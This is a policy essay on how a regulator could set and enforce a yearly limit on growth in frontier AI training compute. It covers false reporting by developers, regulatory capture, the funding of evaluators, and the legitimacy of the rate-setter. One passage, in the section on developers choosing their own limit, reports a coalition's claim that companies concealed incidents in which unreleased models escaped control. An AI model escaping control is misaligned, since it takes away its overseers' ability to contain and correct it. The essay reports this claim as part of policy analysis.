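The earlier formula, g = 4/h, aims at fourfold growth in effective compute a year. If a developer's algorithmic efficiency triples every year, the formula should let its training compute grow by a factor of 1.33 a year. If the developer reports that efficiency only doubles, the formula lets its compute double too. After three years, its effective compute will have grown 216-fold instead of the 64-fold the government intended.

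Using an industry average reduces how much a developer can gain from a false report. If five developers each triple their efficiency but one reports only doubling it, the average falls from 3 to 2.8 and the factor rises only from 1.33 to 1.43. But all five benefit from a low average, so a developer that exposed a rival's false report would tighten its own limit too. Members of a consortium, by contrast, have a reason to expose a rival that cheats on its compute limit.

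A regulator can also promise not to use new information for several years. British utility regulators traditionally set price caps for about five years at a time, which let companies keep the savings they made before the next review. Five years is far too long for AI, because a small error in h compounds every year. The regulator therefore needs evidence other than developers' summaries of their own progress.

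| What the rate-setter needs to know | What developers have | What outsiders can do without it |
|---|---|---|
| Compute used in the largest run | Logs from the chips | Estimate it from the hardware and the length of the run, with errors of up to 30-fold |
| How fast algorithms improve | Comparisons of old and new training methods | Infer a trend from published models, usually months late |
| Abilities of unreleased models | Internal tests and daily use | Very little |
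| Size of the next run | Budgets and chip orders | Watch construction and power supply, which indicate capacity but not how a developer will use it |

Inspectors can check a compute total against chip and power records. An unreleased model's abilities are harder to check because testers need the developer to provide the model.

### The FAA and the 737 MAX

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) certifies new types of airliner, but it has long let manufacturers' employees do much of the work. From 2009 Boeing had its own certification unit, whose members acted for the FAA while Boeing chose, managed and paid them. An FAA office of about 45 staff oversaw the unit's roughly 1,500 members.

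The 737 MAX had larger engines than earlier 737s, which changed how it handled in some conditions. Boeing compensated with MCAS, software that could push the nose down automatically. According to the Transportation Department's inspector general, the FAA at first delegated about a third of the aircraft's certification plans to Boeing, and eventually about nine-tenths. In 2016, late in the project, Boeing made MCAS much more powerful and let it act at lower speeds. A single faulty sensor could now trigger it. Key FAA engineers did not learn about the change.

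Boeing had also assumed that pilots would recognise and correct a malfunction within seconds. The FAA agreed to leave MCAS out of the pilots' manual, and Boeing later admitted to prosecutors that two of its technical pilots had deceived the agency about the system. Bad sensor data triggered MCAS on a Lion Air flight in October 2018 and an Ethiopian Airlines flight in March 2019, and both planes crashed, killing 346 people in total. After the first crash, the FAA estimated that there could be about 15 more fatal crashes over the fleet's lifetime if MCAS wasn't fixed, but it let the aircraft keep flying while Boeing worked on a fix.

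All three routes to capture appear in this case. The FAA depended on Boeing for information. Members of the certification unit depended on Boeing for their pay, and 39% of those who answered an internal survey in 2016 reported undue pressure. A congressional investigation found that FAA managers had sometimes sided with Boeing against the agency's own engineers.

In December 2020 Congress required manufacturers to disclose more about safety-critical systems, gave the FAA a say in who served in the company units that do certification work on its behalf, and restricted the delegation of work on novel features. The FAA had already taken back the job of issuing the final safety certificate for each new 737 MAX. In January 2024, after a panel blew off a nearly new 737 MAX in flight, the agency barred Boeing from building more than 38 of the aircraft a month, and it kept that limit until October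 2025, when it allowed 42. The FAA had been far too close to Boeing, yet it later held back the company's growth for almost two years. Much of that change came only after 346 people died in two 737 MAX crashes, and a compute regulator may not survive its first serious mistake.

In 2019 the FAA's acting head told Congress that doing all its work without delegation would require about 10,000 more employees and $1.8 billion. Direct oversight is easier for AI. *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (Khan, 2026) counts only about five frontier developers and argues that government staff could assess them directly, perhaps sooner than the country could build a private auditing industry.

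### Signs of capture in AI policy

Good evidence on how AI companies influence policy is scarce, because most lobbying happens in private. Wei, Ezell and colleagues interviewed 17 experts for *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?* (2024) early that year. The experts came from government, research and civil society, and none worked for a developer of general-purpose AI. In 15 interviews, they identified agenda-setting (influence over which problems and solutions policymakers consider) as an important channel. Direct advocacy came up in 13, influence over academics in 10, and control of information in nine.

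Most of the experts worried that industry influence would lead to weak rules or none. Only three discussed companies using regulation to hold back competitors, and one called that theory irrelevant when a training run costs billions of dollars. Companies had pushed for a higher compute threshold in the EU's AI Act, an example especially relevant to a growth allowance.

Most of the experts interviewed did not think companies had captured American AI policy. However, the sample was small and not random, and the interviews took place before governments were enforcing any rules on general-purpose AI. Concern has since grown, and in *Big AI's Regulatory Capture*, Birhane, Angius and colleagues (2026) describe companies' influence over regulation as a growing threat to the rule of law.

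People also move easily between companies, research institutes and government. *Trust but Verify* (2026), a Carnegie Endowment report on implementing California's frontier AI law, had 13 writers. By the time it came out in November, one worked at Anthropic and another at the state office that handles incident reports under that law. One of the report's advisers had joined OpenAI. There is no sign that any of them acted improperly, but a new regulator would have to recruit from the same small field.

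### Who chooses and pays the evaluators?

Outside evaluators could make a regulator less dependent on what developers tell it, if developers give them enough access. Anthropic's *Advanced AI Framework* (2026) proposes a law requiring each large developer to regularly engage at least one evaluator with no financial interest in the company. The evaluator would see the company's unredacted risk report, test its most capable models and ask questions. It would then publish a review of the report, including any disagreement about the level of risk.

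That access is good for judging a model's dangers, but it would be less useful for enforcing a compute limit. The evaluator would have to keep details such as the model's architecture, size and cost confidential, and these would help an outsider estimate its training compute. A growth allowance would need a clear exception to this confidentiality so that evaluators could give these details to the rate-setter.

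Anthropic's framework also notes that companies might shop around for a lenient evaluator. It suggests that agencies could rate evaluators and randomly assign the best ones in high-stakes cases. Its other possible safeguards are licensing, a common industry fund and waiting periods before evaluators take new jobs.

Anthropic's leaked draft bill was much weaker. According to Stanciuc, evaluators would register with the Commerce Department, and developers could pay them as long as the payment did not depend on the result. Evaluators would have to report an imminent risk within 72 hours. But Hashim points out that they could certify their own qualifications and that the department could never set standards for them.

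Charlie Bullock of the legal research group LawAI, whom Hashim quotes, expects that evaluators under this system would compete to offer the cheapest and least troublesome audits. Mowshowitz says an evaluator chosen by the developer would probably be the government's only source of information from inside the company. The government would also find it hard to act on a warning. It would have to persuade a federal court that a model posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people. The court would not defer to the department or the evaluator.

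Anthropic's Anthony Cimino replied that the draft was a translation of the framework for a few congressional offices and left out some things the company wanted. He said the damage thresholds came from California law and that the power to halt a model needed protection against abuse. Anthropic would also clarify that states could still set standards for evaluators. TechSpot's *Anthropic wants AI models blocked only if they threaten over $1 billion* (2026) quotes a spokesperson calling the proposals "sensible policies".

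The fear of abuse is reasonable, given the Commerce Department's June letter restricting two of Anthropic's models. That fear justifies giving the company a court hearing, but it doesn't explain why evaluators should certify themselves, especially when Anthropic's framework had already listed better options. Hashim does credit the draft with stronger provisions than the FRONTIER Act on security and automated AI research.

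Critics of the industry want the government to take more control. In a September letter to Senate leaders, Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026) and other groups asked for mandatory independent audits and for safety standards that the government, not the companies, would write. A proposal in the Massachusetts Senate would make large developers hire evaluators every four months, according to The Information's *Anthropic Splits From Google, OpenAI Over State AI Safety Bill*. Frequent reviews would produce fresher evidence, but an evaluator that wants to be rehired has a strong reason to please the developer.

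### Levies instead of negotiated fees

An experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat shows why a ban on payment for favourable results is not enough. Factories there hired private auditors to measure their pollution, and the auditors regularly reported readings just below the legal limit when the true figures were higher. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues instead assigned auditors to factories at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central pool and had other people recheck some of the readings (*Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors*, 2013). These auditors were about 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory complied, and the factories they audited cut their pollution.

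The experiment changed several things at once, so it cannot show how much the source of payment alone mattered, but it strongly supports the combined changes. A law could charge every frontier developer a levy, pay evaluators from the proceeds and let the regulator assign them.

The levy should not depend on negotiations with developers. American drug companies have paid fees for the review of new medicines since 1992, and every five years the government negotiates the terms with them, including deadlines for decisions. Carpenter, Zucker and Avorn (2008), in *Drug-Review Deadlines and Safety Problems*, found that medicines approved just before a deadline were more likely to have serious safety problems later, though the regulator disputed the analysis. OpenAI's proposal for federal AI testing has a similar weakness because, as Khan points out, developers could release a model if the government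 missed its testing deadline.

A levy on developers would not reduce the body's expertise and could pay for more of it. Khan estimates that one House draft implied a budget of about $100 million a year for CAISI, or $20 million from each of five developers. The levy should be a fixed amount, because if developers paid for every FLOP they used, the regulator's income would rise whenever it raised the growth factor.

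### Data and inspectors

The power to demand data is essential, but a regulator may not know what to ask for. In the Boeing case, the FAA could have asked about the changes to MCAS, but its engineers did not know there was anything to ask about. A compute law should therefore require developers to report certain facts without being asked, such as the size of planned runs, major algorithmic improvements and worrying test results from unreleased models. An executive could sign each report and face penalties if it was false.

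The regulator also has to understand the data it receives. A developer could comply by sending millions of pages of logs, so the regulator would need a standard format and analysts who could spot what was missing. It could start with the compute totals, which take the least expertise to check.

Inspectors who work inside a company learn things that never appear in a report, but close contact can make them too sympathetic to the company. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission has kept resident inspectors at nuclear plants since the late 1970s, and the SAFE AI Act would similarly place government evaluators inside AI companies. In 2009, a review for the Federal Reserve Bank of New York found that its examiners had been too deferential to the banks they supervised. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission limits how long its resident inspectors can stay at one site.

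Rotating inspectors between developers reduces the risk that they become too friendly with the company they inspect, but it wastes some expertise. If an inspector needs six months to learn how a developer works, that learning takes up half of a one-year posting but only a sixth of a three-year one. Postings of two or three years would probably be a reasonable compromise, with at least two inspectors at each company so that one can notice if the other has become too close to it.

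### Limits on changing jobs

The evidence is mixed on whether the prospect of a private-sector job makes officials more lenient. *From Revolving Doors to Regulatory Capture?* (Tabakovic and Wollmann, 2018) found that American patent examiners granted more patents to firms that later hired them. But *The Revolving Door and the SEC's Enforcement Outcomes* (deHaan, Kedia and colleagues, 2015) found that lawyers at the US securities regulator who later joined private law firms had generally been tougher while in government, perhaps to show off their skills.

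A strict ban on officials returning to the industry would also keep away the people a regulator most needs. Khan argues that a regulator can't test frontier models well without hiring from frontier developers, and that faster hiring procedures would not close the pay gap with those developers. Officials who could never return would give up a great deal of money.

The safest approach is probably to target the worst conflicts of interest. New officials should sell their shares in AI companies and stay out of decisions about their former employers for a year or two. Anyone who helps choose the growth factor should wait about two years before working for a developer subject to the limit, and the regulator could pay part of their salary during the wait. Junior technical staff could have a shorter wait.

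### Public reasons and rival advice

If the rate-setter published its estimate of algorithmic progress and explained how it reached the growth factor, outsiders could check the calculation. Khan considers public procedure an important protection against capture, because a body that keeps updating its own standards is always open to influence from whoever has the most technical knowledge.

But companies are also better at using public procedures. Yackee and Yackee (2006), in *A Bias Towards Business?*, studied more than 30 federal rules and almost 1,700 public comments on them, and found that agencies tended to change their rules in the direction business wanted but did not respond in the same way to other commenters. Most of the experts in Wei and colleagues' study doubted that transparency would be enough to curb industry influence. Writing explanations also takes skilled staff away from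 other work. Developers will object to publishing trade secrets, but the regulator could publish the largest training compute total without naming the developer.

Publication is much more useful if somebody outside the industry can check the figures by a different method. Volkswagen's diesel cars passed official emissions tests because their software detected when a test was under way. In 2014 researchers at West Virginia University, working for a nonprofit, used their own instruments to measure the cars' emissions on real roads and found them far above the limit. Volkswagen blamed technical faults for more than a year and admitted cheating only after American regulators threatened to withhold approval for its next models.

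A compute law could fund a small second team outside the regulator, give it the same confidential data and require it to publish its own recommended growth factor. The rate-setter would have to explain any large difference between that figure and its own. The team would also need its own computing power, since academics who depend on companies for compute may avoid research that displeases those companies. The team should help design the tests too. Khan warns that a neutral law would in effect put the industry in charge if it relied on benchmarks the industry had shaped.

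This remedy would be the hardest to staff, because both teams would compete for the same few specialists. It may still be worthwhile, since many of the experts Wei and colleagues interviewed saw little hope of preventing cultural capture directly. If the rate-setter's staff gradually came to see the world as developers do, people with different backgrounds and the same data would be the most likely to notice.

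## What would make the rate-setter legitimate?

A rate-setter could be honest, expert and free of industry influence and still have no right to decide how fast anyone builds AI. *The Legitimacy of Global Governance Institutions* (Buchanan and Keohane, 2006) distinguishes two senses of legitimacy. An institution is legitimate in the normative sense if it has the right to rule, which includes making rules and penalizing those who break them. It is legitimate in the sociological sense if people widely believe it has that right.

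A rate-setter needs both the right to rule and people's belief that it has that right. If people trusted it without good reason, it could impose a reckless or unfair growth factor with little resistance. If it had the right to rule but few people believed so, governments might hide data centres and legislators would campaign to abolish it. Its legitimacy is tested when it picks a growth factor that somebody dislikes, because a developer that complied only when it agreed would not really be under a limit. Members of a club have a reason to follow its rules even when one of them seems silly, and Buchanan and Keohane argue that people need a similar reason to comply with a legitimate institution.

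### A standard for international bodies

Buchanan and Keohane judge an international body's legitimacy first by whether it has the ongoing consent of democratic states that respect their citizens' rights, and then by three further conditions. They do not think a body is legitimate simply because governments agreed to create it, since many governments abuse their citizens and so have no legitimate authority to pass on. They also reject the demand that everyone in the world have an equal say, because no global electorate exists.

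| Condition | What it means | How a rate-setter could fail it |
|---|---|---|
| Minimal moral acceptability | The body does not persist in serious injustice, above all violations of basic human rights | It lets governments use data centre inspections to spy on dissidents |
| Comparative benefit | It provides benefits people could not otherwise get, and no feasible alternative is much better | It sets a factor of 4.5, which barely slows anyone |
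| Institutional integrity | Its conduct matches its stated procedures and goals | It quietly exempts a powerful member's military project |

One example of poor integrity is the International Monetary Fund's lending in the 1990s. Research found that the fund enforced its loan conditions less strictly on countries with rich and powerful patrons. A compute agency would face the same temptation with the United States and China.

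The most detailed treaty proposals leave the main decisions to the United States and China. China's consent would make a limit far more effective, but under the consent condition it would add little to the limit's legitimacy, because China is not a democracy. The United States is only one democracy among many, so a rate that the two agreed on would also need the continuing acceptance of countries such as India, Japan, Brazil and the members of the European Union.

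Buchanan and Keohane allow exceptions. The more conditions a body meets, the stronger its claim to legitimacy, but a body that fails one may still be legitimate if the alternative is bad enough and it can correct the fault. Supporters of an emergency limit on AI could reasonably use that argument, but so could anyone who wanted to keep emergency powers indefinitely.

### Tucker's tests for unelected officials

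A national regulator has a similar problem, since voters can dismiss a president but not the members of an independent commission. Paul Tucker, who held this kind of power as deputy governor of the Bank of England, sets out in *Unelected Power* (2018) when a democracy should give it to unelected officials. In *Reining in Technocracy to Increase Democratic Legitimacy*, published in The Regulatory Review, he adds that judges can check whether officials use their powers properly but cannot make up for a lack of democratic authority.

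Tucker would insulate a body from politics only if the public broadly agrees on its purpose, politicians would struggle to stick to that purpose themselves, and the officials would not be making big choices about values or about who gains and who loses. A growth factor easily meets the second condition, because politicians would be tempted to give in once developers have built for faster growth. It fails the third if the officials have full discretion, because the baseline affects which companies and countries stay ahead, and the factor affects how much danger everyone else faces.

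Elected politicians would therefore have to choose the baseline, the exemptions and the range of permitted factors. Officials could then choose a factor within that range as evidence came in. Tucker would have the officials discuss each decision, cast one vote each, and publish the principles they intend to follow.

The legislature would also have to give the rate-setter a clear objective, and outsiders would have to be able to monitor whether it is met. Tucker's standard is stricter here than American constitutional law. The Supreme Court accepted the Clean Air Act's "adequate margin of safety", but Tucker lists the phrase among objectives that are too vague. Such an objective would be easier to defend if the Commerce Secretary set the rate, since Tucker thinks presidential control gives an agency some democratic cover. An independent commission with the same objective would decide for itself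 how much danger the public should accept.

A maximum probability of catastrophe would be more precise, but nobody could tell whether the body had stayed below it. A better objective might be to limit growth in effective compute to fourfold a year, which was the aim of the earlier formula. The legislature would make the main value judgement by choosing fourfold, and outsiders could at least estimate whether the officials had met the objective.

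### Why experts cannot settle the number

Tucker argues that a job like this requires expertise, but that this does not justify giving experts the decision, because they could publish their advice and leave the choice to a politician. That objection is especially strong when people can accept all the advice and still disagree about what to choose.

People who accept the same forecast can still be safer under different limits. Suppose a lower growth factor would delay cures for most fatal diseases by a year and make a catastrophe that kills everyone one percentage point less likely. The higher factor would be safer for an 85-year-old, who has about an 8% chance of dying of disease in that year, but the lower factor would be safer for a healthy 20-year-old, whose chance is well below 0.1%.

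Comparing expected deaths helps only if the totals are far apart. With eight billion people alive, cutting the risk of losing everyone by one percentage point would prevent 80 million expected deaths. About 60 million people die each year, and if the cures would have saved 40 million of them, the lower factor comes out ahead. If the lower factor cut the risk by only half a percentage point, the totals would be equal. The choice would then depend on a judgment that can't come from a model of algorithmic progress, namely how bad it is to lose everyone, including all future generations, compared with losing the same expected number of people one by one.

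### What Americans tell pollsters

Polls can show whether the public broadly agrees on the purpose of a limit. In AP-NORC's *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (2026), 64% of American adults said AI was developing too fast. The pollsters interviewed 2,140 people on September 24–28, with a margin of error of 2.9 points. *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) reports that 27% said the pace was about right and 8% said it was too slow. Majorities in both parties said it was too fast, including 76% of Democrats and 54% of Republicans.

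In February, months before industry leaders called for a slowdown, Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (2026) found almost the same figure, 63%. The desire for slower progress therefore seems fairly stable. Only 19% in the Pew survey thought the pace was about right, and 16% were not sure. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) found that Americans want to slow AI development but not stop it, which is roughly what a growth allowance would do.

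Polls that mention the drawbacks of slowing AI development have had mixed results. In a Fox News poll of 1,001 registered voters, eight in ten preferred a careful approach that manages risks, and two in ten preferred rapid progress to stay ahead of countries like China (Balara, 2025, *Voters say go slow on AI development*). In a Gallup poll, about 80% wanted to keep rules on AI safety and data security even if AI developed more slowly, though the question did not specify the rules. But when a Politico poll asked whether it was acceptable to slow down and perhaps fall behind, respondents split, although 63% saw a real possibility that AI could destroy humanity (Goddard, 2026, *China Fears Drive Polarization On AI Regulations*).

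Americans are even less sure who should be in charge. Bryson Gillette's *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025) surveyed 2,000 adults for the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for limits on advanced AI. People most often said that international scientific organisations, national regulators and independent scientific organisations should decide whether and how to develop it, with technology companies fourth. Nearly three-quarters supported slow, heavily regulated development, and almost two-thirds supported an immediate pause until developers prove that AI is safe.

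Those last results may make people's views look firmer than they are, because respondents could support several approaches at once. Among the people who knew least about what AI can do, 39% supported unrestricted development, yet an immediate pause was one of their three most popular options. Some of them probably agreed with whatever the pollster suggested.

The public doesn't have much trust in any of the obvious rate-setters. In AP-NORC's poll, 39% said that neither party would handle AI well. Fox News found that 63% of registered voters doubted the federal government's ability to regulate it. Gallup (2026) describes public trust in businesses, the main customers of AI companies, as already low, and found that young adults in particular had become more sceptical of how businesses use AI. By contrast, Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found that 86%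 support independent safety standards for AI companies.

These poll results are in tension with Tucker's tests, because the public seems to want a body at some distance from politicians, while Tucker wants politicians to make the choices about values. Most Americans favor slower progress, but a legislature would still have to find out what they would give up for it. The polls also covered only Americans, and a global limit would affect people in other countries too.

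### Countries that bear the risk but have no vote

Almost four-fifths of the world's people live outside the United States and China. A catastrophe caused by either country's developers could kill them too, but under most of the treaty proposals their governments would have little say over the rate.

Many countries already have little say over AI. In 2024 a UN advisory body examined seven major AI initiatives from outside the UN, including the OECD's AI principles and the declaration from Britain's 2023 summit at Bletchley Park. Seven countries had joined all of them, and 118, most of them in the global South, had joined none.

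The UN has since set up two bodies open to all member states. A scientific panel of 40 experts, serving in a personal capacity, is to report every year on AI's risks and opportunities. A Global Dialogue on AI Governance lets all 193 states discuss the subject. The General Assembly scheduled its first two meetings for Geneva in 2026 and New York in 2027. These bodies give excluded countries information and a chance to speak, but neither can make rules, and both deal only with non-military AI. The United States voted against appointing the panel's members.

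The best reply to the complaint is that without a limit agreed by two countries, there would realistically be no limit, and everyone else would face more risk and still have no vote. A country with no frontier developers also gives up very little when others slow down, except that it gets the benefits of AI later.

That is a good reason to accept such a limit at first, but not to exclude other countries permanently. Washington and Beijing would naturally choose a factor that suited their own rivalry, and Buchanan and Keohane warn that even democracies tend to neglect the interests of foreigners. Signatures from weaker countries would be little evidence of legitimacy if refusing meant losing access to AI chips, because their consent would hardly be voluntary.

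### Would latecomers be second-class members?

The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 allows five countries to have nuclear weapons, while all the other members promise never to acquire them. Indian officials have called this "nuclear apartheid", and India never joined. In return, members gained a right to peaceful nuclear technology, and all of them, including the five, agreed to negotiate in good faith towards disarmament. The treaty set no deadline for disarmament, and more than fifty years later all five still have nuclear weapons.

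The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty required its members to decide after 25 years whether to extend it, which gave the members without nuclear weapons a way to press the nuclear-armed members to disarm. They lost that leverage in 1995, when the members extended the treaty indefinitely. In 2017, 122 countries voted for a separate treaty banning nuclear weapons, but no nuclear-armed state has joined it.

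A compute limit with separate baselines would draw the same complaint of unfairness as the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, because whoever started behind would stay behind as long as the limit lasted. The limit's defenders could answer that nearly every country joined the treaty despite its unequal terms, largely because each was safer if its neighbours had no bomb. Countries without frontier developers would also be safer if the leaders slowed down.

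A better answer is to avoid creating two classes of countries. A common ceiling would let a newcomer train models as large as the leader's, whereas the nuclear treaty never allows newcomers the weapons that the nuclear powers have. Most countries already can't afford to train models that large, but a slowly rising ceiling would at least keep the frontier from moving as far out of their reach as it otherwise would.

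Equal limits would mean little to a country that could not buy chips. If exporters used compliance checks as an excuse to exclude competitors, there would again be two classes of country. A treaty could promise members that pass inspection a specific supply of chips by specific dates. A more general promise may be worth little, as the disarmament promise in the nuclear treaty shows.

### Developers choosing their own limit

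Four days after Amodei's September essay on pacing, ARI and 19 other organisations sent Senate leaders a letter asking for safety standards written by the government. They argued that companies had not been fully open about incidents in which unreleased models escaped control, and that voluntary transparency lets companies decide how much to disclose. They also wanted states to remain free to add their own rules.

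The signatories included Consumer Reports, Common Cause and the conservative Institute for Family Studies, as well as groups that work mainly on AI risk. The coalition is broad, though advocacy groups do not necessarily speak for the public. The letter concerns safety standards in general and does not propose a limit on compute growth. Its argument would apply at least as strongly to a growth factor, because the factor determines how quickly the companies can expand.

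*From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026) rates the legitimacy of AI governance on a four-step scale. Its lowest grade, "failing", goes to arrangements in which private actors exercise something like government authority without democratic authorisation or accountability to the people affected. A consortium that set the pace for the whole industry would probably get that grade.

A company needs nobody's permission to slow itself down, so Anthropic's delay to its own training run raises no question of legitimacy. A consortium does raise that question if it can pressure newcomers to obey its limit. It also decides for the public when it picks a high growth factor, since other people bear most of the danger. A private agreement could be a useful stopgap, but it would give developers no good reason to resist a legislature that wanted a lower rate.

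### Could the power to slow AI be abused?

People who dislike concentrated power have good reason to worry about a body that controls the growth rate of AI training compute. If two governments controlled the rate, they could hold down everyone else's AI while exempting their own military projects. Inspectors would learn a great deal about companies and their customers. A ruling party might freeze growth to protect itself from a technology that helped its opponents.

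They have equally good reason to worry about having no limit, since whichever company or government won the race might then control the most powerful AI. In Bryson Gillette's survey, 63% of adults called a massive concentration of wealth and power a good reason not to develop AI that matches human experts.

A body that can only set one number for everyone would be hard to use against a particular enemy. Most of the danger lies in the powers that would accompany rate-setting, such as granting exemptions, gathering data and stopping individual runs. The law should therefore apply the ceiling to government projects and bar inspectors from using what they learn for other purposes. Tucker would also forbid an independent agency to restrict people's freedoms more than its objective requires. For example, counting the operations in a training run does not require reading customers' conversations.

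Emergencies are harder to handle, because officials facing a disaster will want to stretch their powers. Tucker proposes deciding in advance how to deal with this, for instance by letting only elected politicians extend the powers, and only temporarily.

### Ways to earn acceptance

No single procedure answers every complaint about a rate-setter.

| Procedure | Complaint it helps most with | Main drawback |
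|---|---|---|
| Votes weighted by group | Countries without developers have no say | More vetoes and more deadlock |
| Citizens' assembly | Experts or developers are making choices about values | Politicians can ignore it |
| Legislative veto | Nobody elected controls the body | Slow, and sensitive to party politics |
| Published reasons | The body may be hiding favouritism | Useful only if outsiders can check them |
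| Expiry date | Unfair terms may last forever | The limit could lapse by accident |

Giving every country an equal vote is not obviously fair. *Democracy, Legitimacy, and Global Governance* (Lefkowitz 2016) points out that, according to the philosopher Thomas Christiano, law made by equal votes is illegitimate if the voters have unequal stakes. But stakes in AI are hard to rank. A catastrophe would harm a person in Kenya as much as a person in California, while the cost of idle chips would fall mostly on a few companies and their investors.

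Voting by group is a compromise. The International Seabed Authority, which regulates deep-sea mining, has a 36-member council that includes groups of major mineral consumers, investors in seabed mining, exporters of minerals mined on land, and developing countries. Important decisions need a two-thirds majority, and a majority of any one group can block them. The United States never joined, and the authority had still not agreed on rules for commercial mining more than thirty years after it was founded.

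That record is a reason not to give every group a veto over every change. If three groups each had an independent 80% chance of supporting a proposal, it would pass only about half the time. Countries without frontier developers could instead be able to collectively block increases above the default rate, but not cuts. The United States and China would resist even that, though they might accept it in exchange for wider help with enforcement.

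Citizens' assemblies are better suited to questions about values than to annual calculations. Ireland chose 99 citizens at random to consider its constitutional ban on abortion, among other subjects. They recommended lifting it, and 66% of voters agreed in a 2018 referendum. In France, 150 citizens made 149 proposals on climate policy in 2020. President Macron had promised to pass them on "without a filter", but he rejected some at once and the government weakened others. An assembly on AI could consider how much delay to accept for a given gain in safety before a legislature fixes the range for the growth factor. The legislature should have to respond publicly to the assembly's recommendations. An assembly would also be one way to test whether learning about AI changes people's minds. Bryson Gillette found more support for strong regulation among people who knew more about AI's abilities,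 but that does not show that learning about AI increased their support.

A legislative veto would let elected politicians reject a particular factor. In the United States, the Supreme Court ruled in 1983 that Congress cannot cancel an executive decision by a vote of one house. A 1996 law lets Congress overturn an agency's rule through a fast procedure, but the president can veto the measure. If the president's Commerce Secretary raised the factor, opponents might need two-thirds of both houses to stop it. Congress could shift the burden to supporters of an increase by writing a low factor into law and requiring its own approval for anything higher, while still letting cuts take effect at once.

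Published reasons matter most in years when people dislike the result. Buchanan and Keohane compare a secretive institution to a used-car seller who won't let a mechanic examine the car, since outsiders are entitled to assume the worst. The body should explain its value judgements as well as its forecasts, and publish dissenting votes. Governments negotiating a treaty may need more privacy, because open bargaining can encourage them to act tough for audiences at home. They could publish their reasons after reaching an agreement.

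Expiry dates give every member a chance to withdraw consent. Buchanan and Keohane suggest that members might periodically reaffirm the treaty that created an institution. Under a compute limit, only the rate-setter's authority should expire, say after five years, and the ceiling should keep rising at a low default rate. Members unhappy with the rate-setter could then refuse to renew its authority without starting a race.
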